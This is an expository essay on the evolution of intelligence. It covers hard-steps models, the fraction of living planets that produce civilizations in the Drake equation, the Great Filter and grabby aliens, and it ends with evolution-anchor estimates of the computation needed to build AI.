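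The oxygen account may only shift Carter's coincidence, though, because it doesn't explain why a planet's air should take about as long to fill with oxygen as its star takes to make it uninhabitable. If the pace depends on volcanoes, minerals and the cooling of the interior, it has no obvious connection with the Sun's lifetime. Perhaps most planets never get enough oxygen in time, and we live on one of the exceptions. Mills and colleagues accept that a hard-steps model based on geology would then survive. Carter regarded the oxygen as a by-product of an earlier hard step, the origin of sex, in which case it isn't a separate explanation for the delay.

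Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of the oxygen idea. In their model, vertebrates could reach land only after oxygen rose, which they dated to 800 million years ago, and intelligence could evolve only after that. Fast transitions then looked much more likely, but more than 60% of the probability remained on rates that gave intelligence less than one chance in 10^12. The starting assumptions allowed very slow transitions, and the dates couldn't rule them out.

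The oxygen account does limit how many hard steps there can have been since the air became breathable. On the dates Mills and colleagues use, Earth became habitable for people 400 million years ago and should stay so for another 1.1 billion years. We arrived about 27% of the way through that period. The chance of arriving at least that early would be 27% if the period contained one hard step, 7% with two and 2% with three. One hard step fits reasonably well, but three would be surprising. Oxygen also can't explain why people took another 400 million years to appear once the air was breathable.

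### Testing the step from clever animals to humans

In the models above, everything since the first animals, or even since the origin of sex, is a single transition, so they can't show whether the hard part was evolving clever animals or getting from clever animals to humans. But the same reasoning works for a shorter interval.

Our ancestors have probably had complex cognition for 10 or 20 million years. Suppose the step from there to human-level intelligence was hard and couldn't begin until animals with complex cognition existed. If they appeared 10 million years ago, the step was about equally likely to happen at any time in the following 1,110 million years, so the chance of it happening in the first 10 million was 10/1,110, or about 0.9%. The dart model with five steps gives nearly the same answer, because the chance that any particular gap is this short is 1 − (1 − 10/5,600)^5. If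 the animals appeared 20 million years ago, the chance is about 1.8%.

We should compare this with how well an easier step predicts the same gap.

| Average wait | Chance of success in the first 10 million years, if it comes in time at all |
|---|---|
| 10 million years | 63% |
| 100 million years | 10% |
| 500 million years | 2.2% |
| 5 billion years | 1.0% |
| 1 trillion years | 0.9% |

Our quick arrival is about ten times as likely if the average wait is 100 million years as it is if the average wait is a trillion years. Someone who started with even odds between the two should therefore be about 91% confident in the shorter one. But the evidence hardly distinguishes 500 million years from a trillion, so it supports an easy step much better than it rules out a moderately difficult one.

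These waits measure the time until any lineage on the planet first succeeds. With eight clever lineages, a planet-wide wait of 10 million years means a wait of about 80 million years for each lineage. That is consistent with the failures of crows, parrots and the others, which implied a wait of more than about 50 million years per lineage.

Many people find the short gap persuasive even without the calculation. The classic transitions came hundreds of millions or billions of years apart, whereas hominins went from ape-sized brains to farming in less than 10 million years. One participant in the online discussion *How inevitable was modern human civilization* argued that the last steps happened suspiciously quickly for steps that were extremely hard. The participant also questioned whether the previous step was hard, since whales, primates and, to a lesser extent, birds had all evolved large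 brains.

We can also count clever lineages instead of years, which makes the result less sensitive to exactly when our ancestors became clever. About eight such lineages evolved in the last 100 million years, and at that rate another 88 would evolve before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If each of the 96 had the same tiny chance of leading to a civilization and one succeeded, it would be among the first eight only about 8% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the gap of 10 million years, but it supports the same conclusion.

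### What if the rare change came earlier?

The calculation assumes that the hard step could happen only after clever animals had evolved. But our ancestors may have acquired something rare long before their brains grew, such as a way of organising sounds or movements that later made language possible. Crows and octopuses would lack it however clever they became. Once apes had both this trait and large brains, human-level intelligence could have followed quickly, and we could not infer from the short final gap how rare the trait was.

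Hanson suggested something like this. He noted that brains had been growing for tens of millions of years in both mammals and birds, and proposed that the last hard step might have been a potential for language, which arose in mammals but not in birds and went unused until brains were large enough. The mammal and bird lineages split about 300 million years ago. With five hard steps, there is a 24% chance of a gap that long or shorter, so we have no reason to reject this version based on the dates.

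The timing gives less support to the idea that language itself was the barrier. Prokopenko and colleagues consider language and the genetic code the two greatest obstacles, and point out that both are missing from Hanson's list and from the five candidates that Mills and colleagues examined, although Carter had suggested the genetic code from the start. But if language can evolve only in an animal that is already clever and social, our ancestors evolved it within 10 or 20 million years of meeting that condition. They would have been very lucky to do so that quickly if it usually takes billions of years.

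A quick move from clever animals to civilization would take less luck if clever animals usually don't last. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, added to the hard-steps model disasters and evolutionary dead ends that can undo a transition. Hard steps can then happen in quick succession, because a lineage that waits too long loses what it has gained. Suppose a mass extinction wipes out all the clever animals every 100 million years on average. A civilization must then arise before the next extinction, and if one does, there is about a 10% chance that it arises within 10 million years of clever animals appearing, which is ten times the chance without catastrophes.

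But if clever animals had come and gone repeatedly, we would expect a civilization to arise during one of their later appearances. We seem to have arisen during the first, since fossil skulls show no earlier period with anything like today's large-brained birds and mammals. If there would have been about ten such periods before Earth became uninhabitable, the chance of succeeding in the first is about one in ten. Multiplying this by the 10% chance of succeeding so early within that period gives about 1% again. Catastrophes could still matter for earlier transitions, because failed attempts at those would have left little trace. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall suggest that researchers may have underestimated the number of hard steps for this reason.

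The last few million years of human evolution probably didn't include a very hard step, unless our ancestors were lucky. A hard step could still have come earlier, at any point in our animal ancestry, as long as it didn't depend on those animals already being clever.

### Whether other planets have to follow our path

All these models treat evolution as a series of stages, which Lineweaver considers a mistake. Complex cells, sex and human intelligence evolved in one branch of life. Other branches had their own histories, and Lineweaver sees no reason to think that life on another planet would follow the history of our branch. In that case, we can't learn anything about other planets by estimating the waiting times on Earth.

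Hanson replied in a letter to Inference (2022), a review magazine, that Earth's chances are informative because Earth is a sample of the planets that produced a civilization. If a million planets each had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a civilization, and another thousand each had a one-in-ten chance, the first group would produce one civilization on average and the second a hundred. A typical civilization would therefore come from a planet where success was fairly likely. If we learned that Earth's chance had been one in a million, we should doubt that many planets had much better chances.

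Snyder-Beattie and colleagues similarly argue that if there were a much easier way to evolve intelligence, most intelligent beings would have evolved that way, and we should expect to find that we did too.

Lineweaver replied in Inference that the category fits only one species on Earth, the same objection he makes about radio telescopes. He argued that any group that includes aliens should also include our closest relatives, such as chimpanzees and gorillas. He rewrote Hanson's argument with species in place of planets, which made humans the only success and every other species a failure. He added that Asian elephants also evolved only once, and that nobody expects to find them on another planet.

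Lineweaver is right that alien life need not evolve sex or cells with nuclei. But Hanson defined the group by what its members can do, such as controlling nuclear power and travelling in space, and aliens could do those things without being related to us. Bats and birds are both flying animals, although each has closer relatives that can't fly. The elephant comparison, like Simpson's argument, counts only against finding *Homo sapiens* itself elsewhere.

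## The fraction of living planets that evolve technological intelligence

In 1961 Frank Drake proposed an equation for the number of civilizations in our galaxy that we could detect. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by several fractions, such as the share of stars with planets, and by the number of years a civilization stays detectable. Animal minds are relevant to the fraction f_i, the share of planets with life on which intelligence evolves. Drake was looking for beings who could build a transmitter, so in practice "intelligence" here means human-level intelligence, and a planet whose cleverest animals were crows would not count.

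This fraction covers everything from the first microbes to the first engineers, while crows and octopuses are evidence only about the later part. We can separate the two parts by writing

f_i = f_a × f_s

Here f_a is the fraction of living planets that evolve animals, or something equally large and mobile, and f_s is the fraction of those planets where at least one species reaches human-level intelligence. If 90% of planets with animals produce a civilization but only one living planet in a million produces animals, f_i is still about one in a million.

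### From near one to near zero

Drake and the other scientists who first discussed the equation, at Green Bank, West Virginia, put f_i at 1. Some astronomers still do. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) uses a value of 1 for life, intelligence and technology combined, assuming that growing complexity eventually produces an industrial species. Simpson and Mayr thought the chance was close to zero, but neither gave a figure for planets, since Mayr's one in 50 billion was a share of species. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) reports published values of f_i from 0.001 to 1, a range that hardly reflects their pessimism.

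The history of animals somewhat supports a high f_s. Complex cognition evolved about eight times in the last 100 million years, and one of those lineages then reached human-level intelligence in less than ten million. Animals have existed for about 580 million years and may have another 1,200 million left, so humans appeared only a third of the way through the total span. If Earth is typical, nearly every planet where animals last that long should produce a civilization.

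The yearly chance of evolving technological intelligence may also rise as a planet ages, if the number of species keeps growing exponentially. A model with a constant yearly chance would then overstate the odds for early animals and understate them for later ones. Earth could produce further civilizations at ever shorter intervals, if humans left room for them.

Our early arrival counts against several hard steps between the first animals and us, but barely counts against one. With one hard step, a third of the successful planets would evolve technological intelligence in the first third of the period, and with two, about 11% would. The failures of the other clever lineages are compatible with an f_s close to 1 or of only a few per cent. The speed of the last step is evidence for the higher values, unless our ancestors had acquired some rare trait long before they became clever.

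### Kipping's three-to-two odds

Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, tried to learn about the whole of f_i from dates alone. In the model, life begins at one constant rate and then produces observers at another. Both events must happen within the 5.3 billion years that Kipping assumed Earth would be habitable. The first signs of life date from 0.3 billion years into that period if we accept some disputed carbon in ancient crystals, or 0.94 billion years if we don't. Observers appeared after 4.4 billion years.

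Kipping also needed a starting assumption about f, the fraction of reruns of Earth's history that would produce observers. Kipping weighted each value of f in proportion to 1/√(f(1 − f)), which treats optimists and pessimists alike. This puts a 20% probability on f being below 0.1 and only 6% on the equally wide range from 0.45 to 0.55. The reasoning is that nature would have to be finely balanced for about half of all attempts to succeed. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) explains that Kipping and Lewis later applied similar reasoning to the whole cosmos, arguing that it is probably either crowded or empty.

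Kipping could exclude very fast rates for the evolution of intelligence because they fit the dates so badly. The dates were 1.4 to 1.6 times as probable under very slow rates as under the average over all rates. Kipping describes this as betting odds of 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely re-emerge. This doesn't mean there is a 60% chance that intelligence is rare, because the average over all rates includes slow rates too.

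The starting weights give f only about one chance in 1,600 of being below one in a million, so they nearly rule out the extreme rarity that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took seriously. The model also treats the whole route from microbes to people as one event, so it can't separate f_a from f_s. Kipping's 2025 revision, *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, gave the 13 to 1 odds for a fast origin of life but did not recalculate the odds for intelligence.

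### Why a single best guess misleads

Suppose our galaxy has a million living planets, and we think f_i is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a billion. If it is one in a thousand, there should be about 1,000 civilizations, and if it is one in a billion, there is a 99.9% chance of none. The chance of an empty galaxy is therefore about 50%. If we instead put only the average of the two values, about one in 2,000, into Drake's equation, we get 500 civilizations and a chance of an empty galaxy of e^−500, or about one in 10^217, which wrongly makes the silence look very strange.

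Sandberg and colleagues give an example with nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the nine averages gives one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of none would then be about 4 in 10^44. When they instead drew the nine factors at random many times, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time, because a few low values are enough to make the product tiny.

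They then did the same with the Drake equation, first recombining published guesses for each factor and then using ranges they thought the science could justify.

| Ranges used | Median number of civilizations in our galaxy | Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published guesses, recombined | 100 | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges | 0.32 | 52% | 38% |
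| Their own ranges, allowing for the silence | 0.19 or less | 53–99.6% | 39–85% |

The last row covers several ways of interpreting the lack of evidence for other civilizations. Hearing nothing from 1,000 nearby stars changes the estimate little, but the fact that nobody seems to have settled our part of the galaxy changes it a great deal if civilizations would normally spread.

The main conclusion of "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" is that an empty galaxy shouldn't surprise us, which seems right. But evidence about animal minds contributes almost nothing to that conclusion. The paper lets the rate at which life begins vary enormously, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. It lets f_i, the fraction of living planets that evolve intelligence, vary over only three powers of ten, the range of published guesses. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, uncertainty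 about the origin of life leaves a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

Kipping's later result weakens that part of the argument. Most of the empty universes come from rates so slow that life hardly ever begins, and odds of 13 to 1 against slow rates would cut the 38% in the table to roughly 5%. But a later step, such as the origin of the first complex cells, might be the difficult one instead. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* includes f_i among the factors whose uncertainty can span tens of orders of magnitude. If f_i is that uncertain, an empty galaxy would again be unsurprising even if life were common.

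### Silence without rarity

Civilizations could also be fairly common and still escape our notice. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) modelled planets that can move forward or back through four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which a civilization can send and receive signals. They used the model to estimate the chance that a signal from within 500 light years has reached Earth during the roughly 65 years in which we could have noticed one.

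Spahn and Teufl ran 100,000 random combinations of settings for each assumed share of stars with a habitable planet. The median chance of contact was below 7% if 10% of stars had one, and below 42% if 60% did. When they kept only histories like Earth's, in which a Space Age takes about 4.5 billion years to arrive and lasts at least a century, the medians fell below 1% and 6%.

These figures are not estimates of f_i. A radius of 500 light years contains about two million of the galaxy's roughly 300 billion stars, and the simulated Space Ages average between 10 and 10,000 years. Even if many planets produced civilizations, few would be transmitting at the right moment. The simulations also leave out the very hard steps that would make civilizations rare, because the average wait for intelligence in them never exceeds 10 billion years.

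If civilizations are short-lived, that could explain why we hear from none today, but it is a less satisfying explanation for why none has ever taken over Earth. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, works through the most optimistic version of Drake's equation, in which a new civilization appears in our galaxy every year. If each lasts 1,000 years, only about 1,000 exist now and the nearest is probably thousands of light years away, so it is no surprise that we have heard nothing. But about 10 billion would have arisen over the galaxy's history, or one for every ten stars, and it would be odd if none of them had ever taken over Earth. Crawford concludes that civilizations must be very rare unless they are deliberately hiding from us, and doubts that so many would all follow a rule to hide.

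### Where the Great Filter lies

Hanson uses the term *Great Filter* for whatever makes it very unlikely that dead matter leads to a civilization visible across space. Prokopenko and colleagues list his nine stages, from a suitable star to colonizing space. We have completed all but the last. We have been lucky if the improbable stage is behind us, but we will probably fail at it too if it is still ahead.

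Evidence that one stage is easy makes it more likely that the filter lies at another. To see how much the animal evidence matters, suppose the filter is a single stage and we start with equal odds on five possibilities. In the earlier examples, a separate octopus-grade mind was 90 times as likely if such minds evolve easily, and our quick progress from clever apes was about 10 times as likely if that step was easy. The last column adds Kipping's 13 to 1 in favor of an easy origin of life.

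| Where the filter lies | At the start | After the evidence from animals | After adding life's early start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 20% | 32% | 4% |
| From microbes to the first animals | 20% | 32% | 46% |
| From the first animals to clever ones | 20% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| From clever animals to humans | 20% | 3% | 5% |
| After civilization | 20% | 32% | 46% |

If clever animals and humans both evolve easily, the filter must lie before animals or after civilization, and in the table the probability moves to those two places. The exact figures depend on illustrative numbers. The table also omits Hanson's suggestion of an early potential for language, which neither piece of animal evidence would have revealed.

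Equal starting odds probably overstate the chance of a filter after civilization. Sandberg and colleagues point out that such a filter would have to be extremely reliable, because a galaxy in which 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves could still be full of survivors. Someone who initially gave this possibility 2%, and divided the rest equally among the other possibilities, would raise it to about 6% after considering the evidence from animals and early life.

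Telescopes might eventually help locate the filter. Crawford notes that a planet like Earth could support dozens of separate origins of technology over a billion years or more. If astronomers found many planets with rich life and none with technology, the filter would have to come after complex life, unless civilizations were hiding. Anyone convinced that f_s is close to 1 would then have good reason to worry about what happens to civilizations.

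### Grace's argument that the filter is ahead

In 2010 Katja Grace argued that anyone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) should expect the filter to lie ahead of us. Suppose one living planet in a billion produces a civilization that spreads visibly through space. This could be because only one in a billion reaches our stage and all of those go on to spread, or because every living planet reaches our stage and only one civilization in a billion spreads. We would see the same sky in both cases, but the second contains a billion times as many civilizations like ours, so SIA favours it by a factor of a billion.

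The simplest reply is to reject SIA, but that may not be enough. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) proposes a rule that, unlike SIA, has no general bias towards crowded universes. It multiplies the chance that someone with exactly your memories exists by the chance of being that person out of all observers. The first chance rises with the number of people like you, and the second falls as the total number of observers rises. If all observers lived in civilizations at our stage, the two effects would cancel in Grace's example and the rule would favour neither case.

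But civilizations that spread through space also have observers, probably far more than all the others combined, and both cases contain the same number of these civilizations. Counting their members leaves the total hardly different between the two cases, so the effects no longer cancel and most of Grace's factor returns. Brewer and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter whom we count as long as the group is large enough for the question. A question about spreading through space seems to require counting the members of civilizations that spread.

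Sandberg and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion by looking at how the silence should change our estimate of each factor. In their calculation, the silence lowers the median fraction of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but the median lifetime of civilizations by a factor of at most about 2. We were much less certain about the origin of life, so the silence lowers that estimate more. They say this would change if we narrowed our uncertainty about the past stages to less than seven powers of ten. Their result is a good reason not to infer from the silence alone that we are doomed. It doesn't directly address Grace's argument, which gets its factor of a billion from counting observers.

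Someone who accepts SIA could still reject Grace's conclusion if they were confident enough that no such filter exists. To outweigh Grace's factor, they would have to put the chance of a one-in-a-billion filter ahead of us below about one in a billion. That is hard to justify, since civilizations might stay at home because travel between stars is impractical, so a filter ahead of us need not mean extinction. Finnveden avoided Grace's conclusion by assuming that at least one civilization in 10,000 spreads between galaxies.

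### Grabby aliens

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson and colleagues used hard steps to model civilizations that spread, which they call "grabby". In the model, these civilizations expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy. No new civilization can arise in that space once they occupy it. The rate at which grabby civilizations appear rises over time, and it rises more steeply if there are more hard steps.

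The model is meant to explain why we exist so early. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but small stars can shine for trillions of years. If planets around them stay habitable for a trillion years and civilization takes three hard steps, at most about three in a million of the civilizations on those planets would arise in the planets' first 13.8 billion years. In the model, we are early because grabby civilizations eventually fill the universe, and anyone who evolves independently and sees an empty sky must do so before they arrive.

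Quiet civilizations must then also be rare, provided that a reasonable share of them turn grabby. If a galaxy had many quiet civilizations, one would soon have turned grabby, and we would probably see it or not be here. This argument doesn't require intelligence to be hard for animals to evolve, because the hard steps could all have come before the first animal.

If Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps, the model's main premise is false. The puzzle of why we appeared so early also depends on counting planets around long-lived red dwarfs, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues expect to be poor places for life. Hanson and colleagues reply that excluding long-lived planets removes the puzzle only if there were also fewer than two hard steps.

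The weakest assumption may be that expansion is visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread between stars without the galaxy-scale energy use that astronomers look for. If so, an empty-looking sky would be good evidence that no civilization uses energy on that scale but much weaker evidence that none has expanded, and the estimate of how rare civilizations are would be less secure.

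## Using evolution's total computation to forecast AI

AI forecasters have used the history of animal minds to estimate how much computation it might take to develop human-level AI. Evolution searched blindly through possible animals and eventually produced one with human-level intelligence. If we could add up all the computation in this search, we would have a rough upper limit on what a similar search would need, and an engineer with a better method would need less. Forecasters call such an estimate an *evolution anchor*. They measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition, and a computer's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

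### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom made an estimate of this kind in 2012. They assumed that most of the computation needed to evolve a mind on a computer would go to testing candidates by running their brains, so they counted neurons rather than animals. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons, and assuming every insect has that many gives 10^24 neurons. This figure is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. Multiplying by ten to cover all other animals gives 10^25. Humans add little to the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

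To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would have to simulate these neurons a billion times faster than real time. If simulating a neuron at its natural speed took just 1 FLOP/s, the computer would need 10^34 FLOP/s. More detailed neuron models would require more computation.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s needed to repeat evolution in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
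| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom published a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The top of the range matches the table, but the bottom is 1,000 times too low. For 10^31 to be right, simulating a neuron would have to take a thousandth of a FLOP/s, which is what you get if you count the reduction from abstract models twice.

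The slip affects Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of progress would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. At that pace, a century of progress would reach almost exactly 10^31 FLOP/s. Their conclusion is right for the corrected figure of 10^34 but doubtful for the 10^31 they printed. Over a year, the corrected range totals between 3 × 10^41 and 4 × 10^51 FLOP.

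### Cotra's 2020 forecast

The best-known evolution anchor comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra tried to predict when we would have transformative AI (TAI), which is roughly AI that could speed up the world's economic growth tenfold.

Cotra's anchor is the time that animals with neurons have existed multiplied by the computation they perform per second. They have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds. About 10^21 nematodes, or tiny worms, are alive at any time, and Cotra supposed that each performs about 10,000 FLOP/s. Together they perform 10^25 FLOP/s, which makes 10^41 FLOP over the whole period. Today's humans perform nearly as much computation as the nematodes, but for almost all of that period there were few humans or none.

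Insects are a more serious omission. A nematode has about 300 neurons, so Cotra's figure implies about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, the 10^24 insect neurons in the 2012 estimate would perform about three times as much computation as all the nematodes. But adding insects is a small correction to an estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2023 draft by Ahuja and Schmidt, estimates the total from energy instead. It converts the energy Earth receives from the Sun to FLOP at the rate a human body or brain achieves, which gives 2 × 10^40 FLOP for the body's rate and 6 × 10^40 for the brain's. The agreement with Cotra is weaker support than it looks, because the answer depends mostly on the discount for energy that never powered a nervous system. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, all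 the sunlight that has reached Earth since the first neurons would be enough for about 10^47 FLOP, so the discount has to be a factor of about a million to get down to 10^41.

Cotra did not expect AI to need as much computation as evolution used. Evolution's total was one of six anchors, each weighted by how likely it was to be about right given the methods of 2020.

| Basis of the estimate | Middle estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
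|---|---|---|
| Brain activity over a human lifetime, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Roughly brain-sized network, learning from tasks of seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Roughly brain-sized network, learning from tasks of hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Roughly brain-sized network, learning from tasks of months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
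| All animal evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

Cotra combined these with forecasts of spending, computer prices and improvements in method, and estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*. The evolution anchor had little influence on the 2052 date. It mattered more to the claim that AI would probably arrive this century, because Cotra assumed that AI would not arrive this century if it needed more computation than evolution had used.

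Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that by 2022 Cotra had brought the middle date forward to 2040. It attributes the original forecast being too late mainly to AI methods improving faster than Cotra assumed. Cotra's assumptions implied that more computation and better methods would together make training 3.6 times as effective each year, but the actual figure was 10.7. Over five years, these rates compound to 600-fold and 140,000-fold improvements. The choice of anchors contributed little to the error, since using only the most plausible one barely changes the dates.

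### If Earth was lucky

Both estimates assume that one planet's worth of evolution is enough. We would find that evolution had produced intelligence on our own planet even if it rarely does so elsewhere. Ege Erdil therefore argues in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* that we should divide the limit by the chance of success. If only one planet in *N* produces human-level intelligence, someone repeating the search should expect to simulate about *N* planets, and the limit rises to *N* × 10^41 FLOP. If *N* is a million, the limit is 10^47 FLOP. If *N* is 10^1000, as in Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence, the limit is too high to be useful.

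Only luck during the simulated period should count towards *N*. Engineers can start with artificial neurons, so it doesn't matter to them whether the origin of life or of complex cells was a fluke. That leaves about 600 million years of evolution to simulate, and the evidence from animals covers some of that time much better than the rest.

Shulman argues that the independent evolution of intelligence in octopuses and crows rules out a hard step towards their level much after the Cambrian, the period beginning about 540 million years ago when most major animal groups first appear as fossils. The later move from clever apes to humans was probably too quick to have been a hard step.

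Evolving general intelligence may still have depended on luck, either in a rare trait of our own lineage, such as the early potential for language that Hanson discusses, or in the nervous system that octopuses and humans both inherited. If that nervous system was a rare design, engineers who start with different artificial neurons might have to find something equally good. Ahuja and Schmidt list the correction for luck as up to a factor of a million, but the evidence from animals doesn't establish any such upper limit.

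An engineer might not need to multiply the computation by the full factor of *N*. They could run one planet for longer instead of starting *N* separate ones, so that later steps could build on earlier successes. The chance of completing *n* hard steps grows with the *n*th power of the time available, so making up for odds of one in *N* takes only about the *n*th root of *N* times as long.

A comment under Erdil's post applies this to Hanson's model of expanding civilizations, assuming that about one planet in 10^20 succeeds. The search on a single planet would need to run 100 times as long if there were ten hard steps, 10^10 times as long if there were two, and 10^20 times as long if there were one. The period that matters here is the one since the first animals, and the dates fit one hard step in that period better than several. With only one step, running the search longer on one planet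 is no more efficient than starting it again on another.

### A search that was not looking for intelligence

Other considerations lower the limit. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and much of the selection was for other things, such as success in the contest between parasites and immune systems. The same lethal mutations also kept recurring. In dangerous places, animals died too young to benefit much from an ability to learn. An engineer could avoid all this by rewarding intelligence directly, with tests that gradually become harder. Cotra adds that natural populations were as large as their habitats allowed, which was probably far larger than an efficient search would need.

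Shulman and Bostrom couldn't estimate how much less computation engineers would need than evolution used, and wrote that the difference might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Reducing Cotra's total by 25 orders of magnitude would leave about 10^16 FLOP, which a good graphics card can perform in a few minutes. The real difference is surely smaller, but with this much uncertainty we can't predict from the total alone how much computation engineers will need.

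Cotra's best evidence that engineers can use far less computation than evolution did is AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the video game StarCraft II. Its training took about 10^23 FLOP, less than Cotra estimates the world's animals perform in one second. If engineers needed as much computation as evolution used, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a primitive jellyfish.

### Who pays for the environment?

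Nuño Sempere objects in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* that Cotra counts only the computation inside nervous systems. Evolution took place in the real world, so the weather and the movement of prey didn't have to be computed. Anyone repeating the search on a computer would have to simulate an environment too, which could take far more computation than simulating the brains.

Cotra had considered the environment's computation and thought the brains would probably still take more. A model that learns from text needs almost no computation for its surroundings, and running a program that plays a video game takes about as much computation as running the game. One reader of Sempere's post calculated that using 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s for the environment wouldn't much affect the total. This would provide about 10^12 FLOP/s for every 10-metre square of Earth's surface, roughly the speed of a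 high-end graphics card doing high-precision arithmetic. That seems enough to simulate quite detailed physics.

This computing budget is much less impressive if the simulation has to model the surroundings of every animal in detail. It would give each of 10^21 nematodes only 4,000 FLOP/s. Giving each worm 10^11 FLOP/s, still less than a graphics card can perform, would raise the whole anchor to about 10^48 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt also cite an estimate of 10^60 for simulating the Earth molecule by molecule.

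Shulman and Bostrom expect that an artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning would be a better place to evolve intelligence than a copy of nature, and would take less computation. That is a good answer for someone who wants to build AI, and the success of models trained on text supports it. But it means that 10^41 FLOP is an upper limit only if an environment that takes little computation to simulate is good enough. Literally repeating evolution could take more.

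### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejects the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay consists of imaginary conversations, the first with Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that machines would reach human-level intelligence in about 2010. Yudkowsky accepts that human brains show intelligence is possible, so we could foresee that AI would arrive eventually. But he argues that we can't use biology to predict when, because engineers will not use computation in the way brains or evolution did.

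Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in 32 years and that evolution performed 10^41. We can't tell from biology alone which figure engineers will come closer to.

Yudkowsky also expected new ideas to make such calculations obsolete. Astral Codex Ten compares this with aircraft, which nobody could build in 1900 but many people could by 1920. This changed because people learned how to build them, so a forecast based on steadily improving efficiency would have been wrong. Yudkowsky thought AI would probably arrive before the 2050s because researchers would be looking hard for such ideas.

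Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had not made. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the estimates as a way to limit the range of plausible dates rather than pick one. On this view, new ideas don't undermine the evolution anchor, because it is an upper limit on the computation needed to build AI, and new ideas can only reduce the amount needed.

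Cotra and Yudkowsky have both been partly right so far. Astral Codex Ten judged in early 2026 that no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky described had appeared. Progress had come from more computation and better versions of existing methods, much as Cotra assumed, but it had come faster than she forecast, as Yudkowsky expected.

### A hundred seconds of evolution

AI training still uses far less computation than the anchor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) repeats New York Times figures that put a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at nearly 10^27 FLOP. Such figures are often estimates, and some leading models use less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released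 in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, though a reply points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

Even 10^27 FLOP is 14 orders of magnitude below Cotra's anchor. All the world's nervous systems together perform 10^27 FLOP in 100 seconds, by Cotra's estimate.

Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run would match the anchor in about 20 years. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown more slowly, by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If training runs grew at that rate, matching the anchor would take about 27 years. Either way, training runs would have to become 100 trillion times as large as today's, and there is no guarantee that growth will continue that long.

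Cotra's figures assumed the methods of 2020, and better methods have since narrowed the gap. If methods have become three times as efficient each year since then, the remaining gap is about 11 orders of magnitude. But those gains came mostly from training language models and might not carry over to a search that resembles evolution.

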